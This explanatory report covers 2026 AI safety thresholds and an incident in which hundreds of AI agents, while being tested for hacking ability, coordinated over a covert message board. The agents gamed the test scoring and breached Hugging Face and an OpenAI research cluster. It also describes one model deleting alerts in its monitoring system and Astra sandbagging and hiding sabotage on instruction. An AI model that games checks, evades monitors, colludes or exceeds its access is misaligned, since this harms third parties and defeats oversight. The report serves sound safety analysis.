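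Mythos Preview had improved faster than Anthropic's previous trend. The company attributed this to causes other than AI speeding up its research, and concluded that the model was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Rewriting the threshold had not solved the problem that Anthropic described in February. The model had reached the top of many objective tests, so the company had to rely on trends, which are noisy and look backward, and on staff impressions, which are subjective.

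### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days, and their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 long transcripts, so they had to rely heavily on AI to read them. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's earlier incidents.

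The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to exploit a given flaw in a program and retrieve hidden data, called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they shared a server for installing software, and one agent used it to leave messages. About 1,200 agents found this message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

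The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to deceive it. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they took control of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters before a security alert on 19 July led the company to stop the tests.

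OpenAI's thresholds had given only partial warning. The company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, High for cyberattack, so it knew the model was good at hacking. An unreleased research model of similar scale carried out most of the attack. OpenAI was testing both models with weaker safeguards than its products have, including fewer refusals, to measure what they could do.

The detect-then-respond strategy assumes that a developer can safely test a model before deciding how to protect it, but here the test itself caused the harm. The thresholds also concerned what one model could do, while the break-in depended on what the agents were inclined to do and on hundreds of them working together. METR found that the agents reached milestones none could have reached alone.

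There had been more specific warnings outside the threshold system:

| Date | Warning |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | During a Cyber Range test, GPT-5.3-Codex gets into the monitoring system and deletes the alerts it has set off |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents getting forbidden internet access |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity crashes the shared software server |
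| 8 July | After OpenAI rebuilds the server, agents set up a new message board |

OpenAI treated the February episode as evidence of skill and closed the loophole in the test. In July, the leaders responding to the crash did not know about the message board, so they repaired the server and let the tests resume. OpenAI already had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Better monitoring and communication would probably have helped more than a better capability threshold.

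The incident also reopened the February dispute. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, who asked where the misalignment safeguards were, given that OpenAI's models had clearly shown long-range autonomy. OpenAI's earlier defence could not apply to agents that had worked for days.

Johnston and others also thought the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model is Critical for cyberattack if it meets either of two conditions without human guidance:

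- It can find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

The agents had used several zero-days against a real company without being told to attack it, which looks close to meeting the second condition. Johnston acknowledged that the first condition was harder to judge, because the flaws might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. In August it still described GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and in September it said a different model was the first it had designated Critical.

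Anthropic then found evidence that its own models, like OpenAI's, had breached real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Astra and the first Critical designation

OpenAI instead designated GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

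OpenAI went further on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), which states that the model meets the threshold and supports this with working attacks. Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them so that just opening a web page file let Astra run commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. In a separate test on 20 recently disclosed browser flaws, it found and used two more that nobody had reported.

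This designation was affirmative and came less than four weeks after the "cannot rule out" assessment. Biology has had nothing comparable, because a developer cannot let a novice build a weapon to settle the question.

In response to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. Anthropic's newest biological classifiers probably add less than 1%.

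It is unclear how much of this the threshold caused. The training pause began as a response to the break-in, before OpenAI had concluded that Astra might be Critical. The decision of 7 August added requirements, including monitoring whenever Astra used tools, but OpenAI was under intense scrutiny when it made that decision.

OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra, but continued work that met the new requirements. It announced the designation and, at the same time, that its safeguards were sufficient for release. If the promise to halt took effect only on designation, OpenAI had already built the safeguards by then, but if it took effect when the company could no longer rule out Critical, OpenAI kept it only in part.

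OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and at first limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests, the model refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts for hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

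However, Astra's written reasoning had become a less reliable guide to its behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this reasoning was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to reveal incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI had not seen it do this unprompted on a comparable scale, but the finding casts doubt on the kind of monitoring that the company had just extended to all of Astra's work with tools.

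OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In August it said that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the current version and covers every stage of training. It already requires monitoring of training and tests that involve tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had used a similar trigger when it promised sabotage risk reports for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Such rules are easier to apply than a threshold for dangerous ability, because a developer only has to compare two models. But they depend on choosing the right model for comparison, and OpenAI chose GPT-5.6 Sol only after that model had helped to attack another company.
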